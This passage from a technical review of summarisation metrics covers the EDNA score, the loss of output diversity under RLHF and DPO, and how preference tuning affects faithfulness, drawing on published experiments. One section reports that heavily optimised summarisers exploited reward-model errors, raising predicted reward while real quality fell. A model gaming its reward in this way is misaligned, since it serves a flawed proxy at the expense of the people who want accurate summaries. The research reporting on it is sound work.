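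On CNN/DailyMail, Self-Entailment was so low for every method that EDNA measured little beyond *E*. These summaries have several sentences, and one summary entails another only if it supports every sentence in the other. For example, two constrained summaries of an article about the politician Nick Clegg share a whole sentence about a television crew in the family kitchen, but neither entails the other because their remaining sentences report different details. Across the 50 articles, constrained composition had a Self-BLEU of 0.63, which indicates a good deal of shared wording, but a Self-Entailment of only 0.07.

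Errors in *E* therefore carried over almost directly into EDNA. The classifier gave PEGASUS with nucleus sampling a slightly higher *E* than unconstrained composition, so its EDNA was also higher, at 0.70 against 0.66. Annotators, however, rated composition as more faithful, at 3.45 against 3.08 for PEGASUS.

The Walsall story also shows how much EDNA depends on the classifier. The article reports that the club has signed a defender and gives only the surname, Leahy. PEGASUS with nucleus sampling invented a different first name in each of its five summaries: Adam, Matt, Tyrone, Jason and Chris. Constrained composition left out the first name and produced five faithful, nearly identical sentences.

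A perfect classifier would give the five inventions an *E* of 0, and therefore an EDNA of 0. It would give the faithful sentences an *E* of 1. On a strict reading, 8 of their 20 ordered pairs are entailments, so *S* is 0.4 and EDNA is 0.75. But an invented first name is a small error in a mostly supported sentence, and a real classifier may only partly detect it. If it gave the inventions an *E* of 0.6 and still found no entailment between sentences with conflicting names, the inventions would also score 0.75.

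### Agreement with human ratings

Narayan and colleagues compared seven automatic measures with the annotators' ratings, using Spearman's correlation:

| Measure | Rated faithfulness | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.197 | −0.164 |
| BERTScore | 0.209 | −0.195 |
| Entailment (*E*) | 0.588 | −0.067 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU | −0.208 | 0.880 |
| 1 − Self-Entailment | −0.187 | 0.771 |
| 1 − Self-BERTScore | −0.198 | 0.873 |
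| EDNA | 0.482 | 0.174 |

EDNA is the only measure that correlates positively with both the faithfulness and the diversity ratings, which Narayan and colleagues present as its advantage. But its correlation with diversity is weak, and reporting two simpler measures, entailment for faithfulness and Self-BLEU for diversity, would have matched both sets of ratings more closely.

EDNA probably correlated weakly with diversity because it is a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of its two parts. For all five methods on XSum, the smaller part was *E*, so EDNA mostly followed faithfulness.

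Self-Entailment also agreed less well with the diversity ratings than Self-BLEU did, although Self-Entailment is the one designed to detect differences in content. Some of the methods repeated text word for word, which probably favoured Self-BLEU.

### Why the published scores are lower than the formula suggests

All nine published EDNA scores are lower than the formula gives when applied to the published averages of *E* and *S*. For constrained composition on XSum, *E* is 0.43 and *S* is 0.40, so the formula gives 2 × 0.43 × 0.60 / 1.03, or 0.50, but the paper reports 0.35. The differences range from 0.04 to 0.20, which is too much for rounding to explain.

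The probable explanation, inferred from the numbers, is that Narayan and colleagues calculated EDNA for each document and then averaged the results. For example, one document's summaries might all be faithful and identical, so *E* is 1, 1 − *S* is 0, and EDNA is 0. Another's might all be different and false, so *E* is 0, 1 − *S* is 1, and EDNA is again 0. The average EDNA is then 0, but averaging *E* and 1 − *S* across the documents first gives 0.5 for each, and the formula gives 0.5.

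Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, analysed the same problem in F1 scores for classifiers. They proved that the average of the harmonic means never exceeds the harmonic mean of the averages, and that the gap can reach 0.5. The gap is widest when some cases score high on one component and other cases score high on the other, as in the two-document example. Their proof concerns precision and recall across classes, but the algebra also applies to *E* and 1 − *S* across documents.

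Focus sampling, which has the largest gap (0.29 from the formula and 0.09 in the paper), fits this explanation. Aralikatte and colleagues had noticed with one of their models that beam search on a restricted vocabulary often returns the same summary repeatedly, but occasionally a completely new one. Every document with five identical summaries would contribute an EDNA of about 0, however faithful the summaries were.

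The order of averaging can also change a ranking. On XSum, unconstrained composition scores 0.41 with the formula and PEGASUS with nucleus sampling scores 0.38, but their published scores are tied. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the individual scores, and ask researchers at least to state which calculation they used. Averaging by document is also more meaningful for EDNA, because an editor wants several good summaries of the same article, and varied summaries of one article do not make up for repetitive summaries of another.

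### Scores from different classifiers

An EDNA score can be interpreted only in relation to the classifier used to calculate it. Christopoulou and colleagues, for example, used SummaC, which splits texts into sentences before comparing them, instead of the original BERT classifier. In the SummaC paper's example, the same summary scored 0.91 when compared whole and 0.67 when compared sentence by sentence. If 1 − *S* is 0.6 in both cases, EDNA is 0.72 with the first value and 0.63 with the second.

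The difference can be much larger. S2, S3 and S4 each draw on more than one sentence of the cat post, so a strict version of SummaC would put *E*, and therefore EDNA, near 0. A perfect classifier that read the whole post would give the same set 0.80. Splitting doesn't affect *S* here, because each summary is only one sentence. A change in method can therefore change *E* without changing *S*, even when both come from the same classifier.

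The training data matters even when the method stays the same. Stasaski and Hearst ran their diversity measure with two versions of one language model, one fine-tuned on MultiNLI alone and the other on MultiNLI and three more datasets. The measure's correlation with the intended variety of content was 0.59 for both versions, but its correlation with temperature was 0.58 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

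An EDNA of 0.35 in one paper and 0.50 in another does not show that the second summariser is better. The scores are comparable only if both papers used the same classifier, way of splitting texts, number of samples, decoding settings and order of averaging.

### The exchange rate between faithfulness and diversity

Any combined score implies a rate at which a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in the other. With a simple average the rate is fixed, one point for one point. With the harmonic mean it changes. A small gain in *E* is worth

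$$\left(\frac{1-S}{E}\right)^{2}$$

times as much as an equal gain in 1 − *S*. Using the published XSum averages, this is about 14 for PEGASUS with nucleus sampling, whose summaries were varied but seldom supported. For constrained composition it is about 2.

The rate reverses when faithfulness is higher than diversity. If a summariser has an *E* of 0.9 and a 1 − *S* of 0.3, diversity counts nine times as much as faithfulness. Changing the settings so that *E* falls to 0.8 and 1 − *S* rises to 0.4 would raise EDNA from 0.45 to 0.53. Few people who rely on summaries would want that change. As summarisers become more faithful, EDNA will increasingly depend on how much their summaries differ.

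EDNA gives the two parts equal weight, but the general form of the harmonic mean does not require this. Van Rijsbergen's F-measure, from which F1 comes, has a parameter for the relative importance of the parts. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) describes it as the number of times more important one part is than the other. With *w* for that parameter, to avoid confusion with the β of preference tuning, a weighted EDNA would be:

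$$\text{EDNA}_w=\frac{(1+w^2)\,E\,(1-S)}{w^2E+(1-S)}$$

A *w* of 1 gives the ordinary score, and a larger *w* favours diversity. Applied to the published XSum averages, the formula gives:

| Method | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained composition | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Composition | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Nucleus, PEGASUS | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On XSum, constrained composition is well ahead at the two lower weights but last of the three methods at the highest. On CNN/DailyMail, it ranks first at all three weights. The conclusion that it is the best method on XSum therefore depends partly on the choice of weight, and someone who mainly wanted variety could reasonably disagree.

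*Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) explains when this happens. The weight hardly affects the ranking if systems that improve on one measure also improve on the other, but a small change in weight can reorder the systems if gains on one measure come with losses on the other. Among the three methods in the table, every gain in entailment came with a rise in Self-Entailment, so their ranking depends on the weight.

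### One number or two

The best argument for a single score is that each part is easy to maximise alone. A summariser that copies the document's first sentence five times has a perfect *E*, and one that produces five unrelated pieces of nonsense has a perfect 1 − *S*. The harmonic mean gives both 0, whereas a simple average would give both 0.5. A single score also lets developers rank many decoding settings automatically. Narayan and colleagues used EDNA this way when they varied the temperature and nucleus probability on CNN/DailyMail, and constrained composition with *p* = 0.95 scored highest.

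The protection is incomplete, because a summariser could copy a different source sentence each time. The three sentences of the cat post are all faithful and none entails another, so as a set of summaries they have an EDNA of 1. EDNA does not measure relevance, so a developer needs a separate check that the summaries cover the important points.

The score is also hard to interpret. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that even F1 rests on flawed assumptions and is unsuitable for most of its uses. F1 at least combines two measures, precision and recall, that count the same correct answers. *E* and 1 − *S* measure different things, so an EDNA of 0.35 can't be read as a proportion.

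Shypula and colleagues avoid much of this by setting a minimum standard first. In one version of their measure, they discard the outputs that fail it, count the different meanings among the rest, and divide by the number of outputs sampled. With faithfulness as the standard, the four cat summaries would score 2/4, because S1 fails and S2 and S4 share a meaning. The pair S2 and S4 would score 1/2 instead of 0. An invented claim can raise EDNA but never this score. But the method needs a clear pass mark and a way to decide when two summaries mean the same. Both are easier to define for the computer programs in their main tests than for prose.

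Their results also show why any combined score should be reported with its components. Among the programs that ran without errors, those from preference-tuned models were less varied than those from other models. The tuned models still had higher combined scores because many more of their programs ran. A reader who saw only the combined score could wrongly conclude that tuning had made the working programs more varied.

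## Why preference tuning makes summaries more alike

A preference-tuned summariser may write the same summary of a post nearly every time, even when another is almost as good. This happens largely because the training objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Experiments confirm that summaries become less varied, but their results differ on which training stage removes most of the variety and whether wording becomes less varied along with content.

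### How a small difference in reward grows

The best solution to the KL-penalised objective, π*, is the reference model's probability for each summary multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled. To see why it is the best, rewrite the objective for a single document:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big]$$

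Training cannot change β log *Z*(*x*), so the objective is highest when the divergence from π* is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Z*(*x*) cancels when one compares two summaries, *a* and *b*, of the same document:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model writes only S3 (the landlord's deadline) and S4 (the unpaid food), each half the time, and the reward model scores S4 higher by 0.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers would choose S4 about 55% of the time, so they barely prefer it. The tuned model's preference can be much stronger:

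| β | Probability of S4 | Chance that two samples are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 96% |

As β approaches zero, the model writes S4 every time. The effect depends on the reward difference divided by β, so the same β can make summaries more alike with one reward model than with another whose scores are closer together.

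Under the formula, tuning doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two summaries that earn the same reward. A third summary, S2, gives the same news as S4 in other words. If it earns the same reward as S4 and the reference model writes all three summaries equally often, the tuned model at β = 0.1 writes S2 and S4 about 47% of the time each and S3 only 6%. The chance that two samples differ in wording falls from 67% to 56%, while the chance that they report different news falls from 44% to 12%. A reward that depends more on content than on phrasing can therefore remove most of the variety in content but leave much of the variety in wording.

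### What DPO adds

DPO has the same optimum, because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from this formula. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, DPO would reach π*, but real datasets are finite, which can push it past that optimum.

If 100 labellers compared S3 and S4, and 55 chose S4, the average DPO loss would be lowest at an implied reward difference of 0.2, which correctly represents a 55% preference. But a dataset often has only one choice for each pair. If the only labeller chose S4, the loss is 0.60 at an implied difference of 0.2, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and it keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of β. In practice, the difference grows less because training stops after a limited number of steps and opposite choices on similar pairs partly balance out. A reward model fitted to single choices can also exaggerate differences, but in RLHF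 a separate KL term limits how far the summariser moves from the reference model.

The DPO loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two summaries change relative to each other. If S4 falls from 20% to 10% and S3 from 20% to 1%, the loss improves, even though both summaries become less likely. The probability they lose goes to summaries that no labeller compared. The loss doesn't determine whether those summaries are varied, so only experiments can show how much a particular DPO run narrows the output.

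### Supervised tuning, best-of-N and RLHF on Reddit posts

Earlier studies had found that RLHF reduced variety in particular settings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of the training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TL;DR posts and summaries. They then used this supervised model to build an RLHF model, trained by PPO with β = 0.05, and a best-of-N system that chose from 16 summaries.

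They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and compared the summaries of the same post to measure variety for a single post. To measure variety across posts, they compared one summary of each post. They used EAD for wording, Sentence-BERT distance for content, and Stasaski and Hearst's measure of entailment and contradiction.

For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the supervised model's in both EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, though the entailment measure showed no meaningful difference. Across posts, the gap between the two models was much smaller. An editor who asked for several summaries of one post would notice the loss of variety, but a reader who saw one summary each of many posts might hardly notice it.

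Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of an older model, OPT, on parts of the same dataset. These are the scores for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Supervised, one post | RLHF, one post | Supervised, across posts | RLHF, across posts | Best-of-N, across posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
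| Entailment measure | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so this model was writing nearly the same summary every time for a given post, but its variety across posts matched the supervised model's. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, lost variety across posts too. Its Sentence-BERT distance was 0.63 after RLHF, compared with 0.73 for the supervised model.

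The best-of-N results help separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method. In the LLaMA experiment, best-of-N summaries varied across posts at least about as much as the supervised model's, measured by EAD and Sentence-BERT distance. Choosing summaries with a reward model therefore does not by itself explain RLHF's loss of variety across posts. The study did not report best-of-N's variety for a single post, where selection could matter more. In the example with only S3 and S4, best-of-16 would return S3 only if all 16 draws were S3, a chance of one in 65,536. A real summariser has many more possible outputs, so the selected summary would usually differ between batches of 16.

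The less varied models also wrote better summaries. When GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with the reference summaries, best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then supervised tuning, on both TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail. On a small sample of TL;DR summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about 70% of the time.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They tested 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarising TL;DR, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For each prompt, they drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 with *p* = 0.95. They measured diversity using EAD, Sentence-BERT distance, the Vendi Score and a version of Stasaski and Hearst's measure.

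Two branches of the family went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Think branch learned from about 2.3 million answers that two other models had written, with their reasoning included. The Instruct branch started from Think's supervised model and had another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples, which came from a wider range of sources and didn't include reasoning. A third branch, RL-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

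The table gives the change in Sentence-BERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance:

| | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| TL;DR | −53 | −2 | +1 | −24 | −19 | +1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
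| XSum | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |

On average, the finished Think model kept 38% of the pretrained model's distance and the finished Instruct model kept 34%. Nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost a great deal in DPO, particularly on the two news datasets.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data. Two teacher models with similar backgrounds give similar answers, so a model that imitates them already gives uniform answers before DPO begins. DPO therefore removes less variety from it than from a model trained on more varied sources. This is plausible, but the branches also had different starting points and different DPO pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data. It does show that a small loss of variety during DPO is not evidence that a summariser's output is still varied.

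Reinforcement learning alone reduced this distance much less. The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the pretrained model's distance on TL;DR, 71% on CNN/DailyMail and 94% on XSum. However, they were trained with rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code, so these results are weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model for summaries.

The pretrained model also sets too high a baseline for variety, because some of its variety probably came from failed attempts at summarising. It had not been trained to follow instructions, and an LLM judge preferred its summaries to the references only 26% of the time on TL;DR and 27% on XSum. Comparing Instruct's supervised model with its DPO model is a better test of preference tuning.

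### The same content in different words

These are the scores on either side of that step. The win rate is how often the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the model's summary to the reference:

| Dataset and stage | Sentence-BERT distance | Vendi Score | EAD | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, supervised | 0.268 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 72% |
| TL;DR, after DPO | 0.202 | 2.4 | 0.71 | 70% |
| CNN/DailyMail, supervised | 0.223 | 2.4 | 0.43 | 20% |
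| CNN/DailyMail, after DPO | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 95% |
| XSum, supervised | 0.282 | 3.2 | 0.58 | 52% |
| XSum, after DPO | 0.083 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 94% |

On CNN/DailyMail, DPO cut the Sentence-BERT distance between summaries by two-thirds, while EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.43 to 0.53. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that DPO made the summaries more varied. By the Vendi Score, 16 summaries of an article had about as much variety in content as one and a half completely different texts. The pattern was the same but weaker on TL;DR. On XSum, both measures fell, EAD by only 12% and Sentence-BERT distance by 71%.

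The trade-off between summary quality and variety also differed by dataset. On the news datasets, the win rate rose steeply as variety fell. On TL;DR, DPO reduced the distance between summaries by a quarter without improving the win rate.

Preference tuning sometimes makes wording less varied. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, EAD fell sharply along with Sentence-BERT distance. Their models learned from choices between summaries of Reddit posts and wrote short summaries in the same style. Olmo 3 is a general assistant, and its outputs were much longer, averaging 283 words on TL;DR across the 13 models. A long summary leaves more room to rephrase, and two long summaries that both cover the whole post may have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues found no consistent link between output length and diversity across tasks, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length when two models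 summarise the same document.

Measures of content can also disagree. Self-Entailment, the version of Stasaski and Hearst's measure used for Olmo 3, is 0 when outputs entail one another and 1 when they are neutral. During Instruct's DPO stage, it fell from 0.99 to 0.77 on XSum but rose from 0.71 to 0.84 on CNN/DailyMail, where Sentence-BERT distance had fallen most steeply. Two summaries can have similar embeddings even if an extra detail in each prevents entailment, so Self-Entailment, and therefore EDNA, could miss some narrowing.

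### How much of the lost variety was error

A summariser that stops writing the false S1 becomes less varied, but that loss does no harm. If most of the lost variety comes from removing false text such as S1, preference tuning is working as intended.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They calculated Sentence-BERT distance for all 16 outputs and then for the correct ones alone. If tuning only removed mistakes, the distance among correct outputs would stay the same. By their estimate, the share of the loss that remained among correct outputs was:

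- about 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format;
- 57% to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems;
- 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks;
- less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming set.

The exact shares are uncertain. Dividing the published scores for the finished Think model gives about 70% on the mathematics sets and 65% on MBPP. Either way, removing errors explains some of the loss, and the amount depends heavily on the task.

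The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model several times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model gained 24 percentage points when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers instead of a single answer. The finished Think model gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was far more accurate to begin with and partly because its answers were nearly identical. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs, also helps less when the summaries are alike.

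No such split exists for the three summarisation datasets, because summarisation has no single correct answer. A researcher could approximate it by discarding summaries that a faithfulness detector rejects and measuring the variety of the rest. That would remove S1, but not a faithful summary that leaves out everything important.

Shypula and colleagues defend preference tuning more strongly, arguing that variety matters only among outputs good enough to use. On their 108 programming tasks, preference-tuned models wrote more working programs than supervised models, but those programs were more alike in what they did. They found no detectable difference in lexical diversity. This pattern resembles the Olmo 3 result on summaries.

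Shypula and colleagues also tested models on 100 creative writing prompts, a task closer to summarisation. Preference-tuned models wrote stories with more varied wording but more similar ideas than supervised models did, according to an LLM judge. When the researchers weighted each pair of stories by quality, the preference-tuned models scored higher for diversity.

Whether this would hold for summaries depends on how good the supervised model already is. Suppose each summary is either usable or not, and a pair of summaries counts only if both are usable and they differ in content. If half of the supervised model's summaries are usable, and 80% of usable pairs differ, then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20% of all pairs, count. If tuning makes 90% of summaries usable but only 40% of usable pairs differ, the figure rises to 32%. But if 90% of the supervised model's summaries were already usable, the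 same tuning would halve the figure, from 65% to 32%. As supervised models improve, gains in quality can offset less of the loss in diversity.

### Attempts to keep more variety

Raising β should be the simplest remedy, because it keeps the summariser closer to the more varied reference model, but the evidence is mixed. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 for a small summariser. Variety increased and the reward fell, as the formula predicts. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1.0, larger values made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse.

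The optimal policy cannot explain that result, because at β = 1 a reward difference of 0.2 should move two equally likely summaries only from 50% each to 55% and 45%. But the formula describes perfect optimisation, which PPO only approximates, so some of the narrowing may come from the training process itself. If so, changing β is an unreliable way to control the narrowing.

Sun and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar choices to the usual reward. As the summariser writes, a small network predicts how the reference model's internal representation of the text will change with the next token. The bonus grows with the prediction error. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for a choice shrinks as it becomes familiar. The summariser gets no bonus for choosing its most probable token, which leaves about 20% of tokens eligible.

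They tested this on TL;DR with four models, drawing ten summaries of each of 2,000 posts at temperature 1. Lower scores mean more variety on both measures here, because the Sentence-BERT figures are similarities instead of distances:

| Model | Self-BLEU: supervised | RLHF | With curiosity | Sentence-BERT similarity: supervised | RLHF | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
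| Gemma-7B | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The curiosity bonus increased diversity in every model, mostly in wording. It recovered 8% to 50% of the lexical diversity lost in RLHF, as measured by Self-BLEU, but only 6% to 18% of the diversity in content. This makes sense because the bonus rewards an unusual token whether it begins a new point or merely replaces "food" with "meals". All four models remained less varied than their supervised versions.

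The gain in variety did not lower the average reward, which stayed the same for Gemma-7B and rose slightly for the others. However, the same reward model had been used to train the summarisers, so the scores could not reveal faults that it failed to detect. Sun and colleagues also did not measure faithfulness on TL;DR. This is a significant gap, because a bonus for less likely tokens could encourage a summariser to write "now" where the post supports "not". Extending the bonus to every token lowered Gemma-2B's average reward from 0.95 to 0.88 without making its summaries more varied.

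Sun and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards variety directly, by giving the model a bonus when its outputs have low Self-BLEU and low Sentence-BERT similarity. This worked less well. With three of the four models, its summaries were more similar in content than those from ordinary RLHF.

The Olmo 3 results suggest two other possible remedies, both with drawbacks. One is to turn off the Think model's written reasoning, which roughly doubled the Sentence-BERT distance between its summaries on TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail, and nearly doubled it on XSum. These results are an exception to Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that turning off reasoning recovers no variety. However, the summaries also got worse, with the win rate falling from 38% to 13% on TL;DR and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail.

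The other possibility is broader training data, which Karouzos and colleagues recommend to developers who value variety. When Instruct's extra round of supervised fine-tuning followed Think's, Sentence-BERT distance rose from 0.168 to 0.268 on TL;DR and from 0.083 to 0.223 on CNN/DailyMail. The win rate rose from 32% to 72% on TL;DR but fell from 97% to 20% on CNN/DailyMail. The extra round changed both the format of the answers and their sources, so a direct test would have to vary only the number of sources.

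## How preference tuning changes faithfulness, and what happens to relevance

Developers can tune a summariser towards the summaries people prefer overall or towards the most faithful ones. In the best-known study of tuning for overall preference, labellers found the tuned summaries more accurate, but on automatic measures the faithfulness of similar models mostly stays level or falls. Tuning for faithfulness usually raises it and often makes summaries less similar to the references. The summaries do not always become less relevant, though. In one experiment ROUGE fell, but people thought the tuned summaries captured the main points better.

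### Training on people's overall preferences

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important information, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models tuned on labellers' preferences scored higher than the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger tuned model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

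Accuracy rose even though it was only one of the things labellers considered. But coverage can outweigh it. In one post, somebody planning a wedding worried that trying on dresses might make them cry about their absent mother and offend their future mother-in-law. One summary reported doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. The researchers called it inaccurate because the poster never explicitly expressed doubts about the dresses. The other summary was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the offence, leaving out most of the post. Four of the seven labellers chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this pair out of ten to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how common such choices are. Most pairs in the training data had only one labeller, so on a pair like this the reward model would learn from that one person's choice.

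Length explains some of the improvement. The tuned models wrote longer summaries than the posters did, within a limit of 48 tokens. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each choice between two summaries from the models that wrote them and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This reduced the tuned models' lead over the reference summaries by about five percentage points. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the larger tuned model and its supervised counterpart.

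The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. Labellers had edited some summaries to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version above the original just under two-thirds of the time, while other labellers preferred it 76% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%.

The reward model gave lower scores to many summaries with factual errors. It scored an original summary above one with the people's roles reversed 97% of the time. When a labeller corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", the reward rose by 0.64, which is a 65% preference for the correction under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the model also made mistakes on small changes in wording. In a post about a friend who smashed the poster's phone, correcting "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone" lowered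 the reward by 0.64.

With enough optimisation, a summariser can exploit mistakes like these. The researchers trained models with different values of β against an earlier reward model. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, even though the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions correlated negatively with labellers' preferences.

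ROUGE was a worse target for optimisation than a reward model. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner than with the reward model, and at a much lower level. ROUGE scores matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from the tuned model, which is no better than guessing.

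### Automatic measures of preference-tuned models

Two later papers measured faithfulness before and after tuning on the same kind of preferences. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tested GPT-J, the much smaller BART and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Both used AlignScore, the entailment measure that compares each summary sentence with chunks of the document. These are their results on TL;DR, on a scale of 0 to 100:

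| Model and training | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, PPO | 89.2 | 83.1 | 26.7 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, DPO | 89.2 | 88.1 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| BART, RLHF | 84.9 | 73.1 | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2, RLHF | 91.4 | 90.2 | 15.6 | 18.3 |

The GPT-J figures come from Choi and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also report a fall for GPT-J, from 89.6 to 81.5, but both groups used the same publicly released PPO model, so the two results are not independent.

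AlignScore fell in all four rows, though only slightly in two. The two GPT-J rows are the most informative because PPO and DPO learned from the same human comparisons. DPO lost one point and PPO lost six. The comparisons alone therefore don't explain PPO's larger loss, which may come from that particular run or from the greater drift that PPO allowed.

Measurements of faithfulness also conflict. FactCC is an older classifier trained to spot factual errors in summaries. On the released GPT-J models, Choi and colleagues found that the FactCC score fell from 64 to 54 with PPO, while Ye and colleagues found that it rose from 31 to 34. Both teams tested the same models on the same dataset, so they must have generated or scored the summaries differently.

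In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) scored the summaries that the OpenAI researchers had released from their own 6.7-billion-parameter tuned model. An entailment classifier accepted 94.6% of them, against 94.1% for a supervised T5 model that Roit and colleagues had trained. The tuned model's summaries were about a third longer, at 37 words against 28, which gave them more room for error. These results show no sign of the large loss in the open GPT-J copy, although they aren't a before-and-after comparison because T5 is a different model.

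The labellers' higher accuracy ratings may therefore be right for the original model, while the open copies turned out worse. AlignScore may also be penalising acceptable rewording of Reddit posts, a kind of text its developers had little chance to test it on. Either way, tuning on overall preferences does not reliably improve faithfulness. Choi and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both cite Tom Hosking and colleagues, who found that people's overall judgements of a text often overlook factual errors.

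### Building training data for faithfulness

Five methods optimise for faithfulness. Four build pairs of summaries for DPO, and the fifth uses an entailment score as the reward.

**Model-based Preference Optimization (MPO)**, Choi and colleagues' own method, needs neither human judges nor a faithfulness measure. The supervised model summarises each document once with beam search and once by sampling at a high temperature (5 for GPT-J), and DPO trains it to prefer the beam-search summary. In the earlier example of words to follow "My flatmate left her", a temperature of 5 raises the probability of "sofa" from 3% to 18%, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unsuitable words. On TL;DR, the sampled summaries had an average AlignScore of 25, and the beam-search summaries 89.

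Such pairs are easy to tell apart, so the model may learn little from them about subtle errors. But the method failed when the pairs were too similar. When Choi and colleagues replaced the sampled summary with one produced by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, AlignScore fell from 89 to 52 and ROUGE-L from 27 to below 1. Beam search does not reliably produce better summaries than greedy decoding, so many labels were probably wrong as well as hard to learn from.

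Ye and colleagues deliberately pair similar summaries, so that the main difference between them is more likely to be factual. They take either the two best results of one beam search, or the best result and the summary made by always choosing the most likely token. They then score both summaries against the document with two automatic measures, SummaC's convolutional variant and a comparison of sentence embeddings. A pair goes into the training data only if the same summary scores higher on both measures, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. For S1 and S4, the cat summaries that differ only in "now" and "not", identifying the better summary would depend on whether these measures detected the contradiction.

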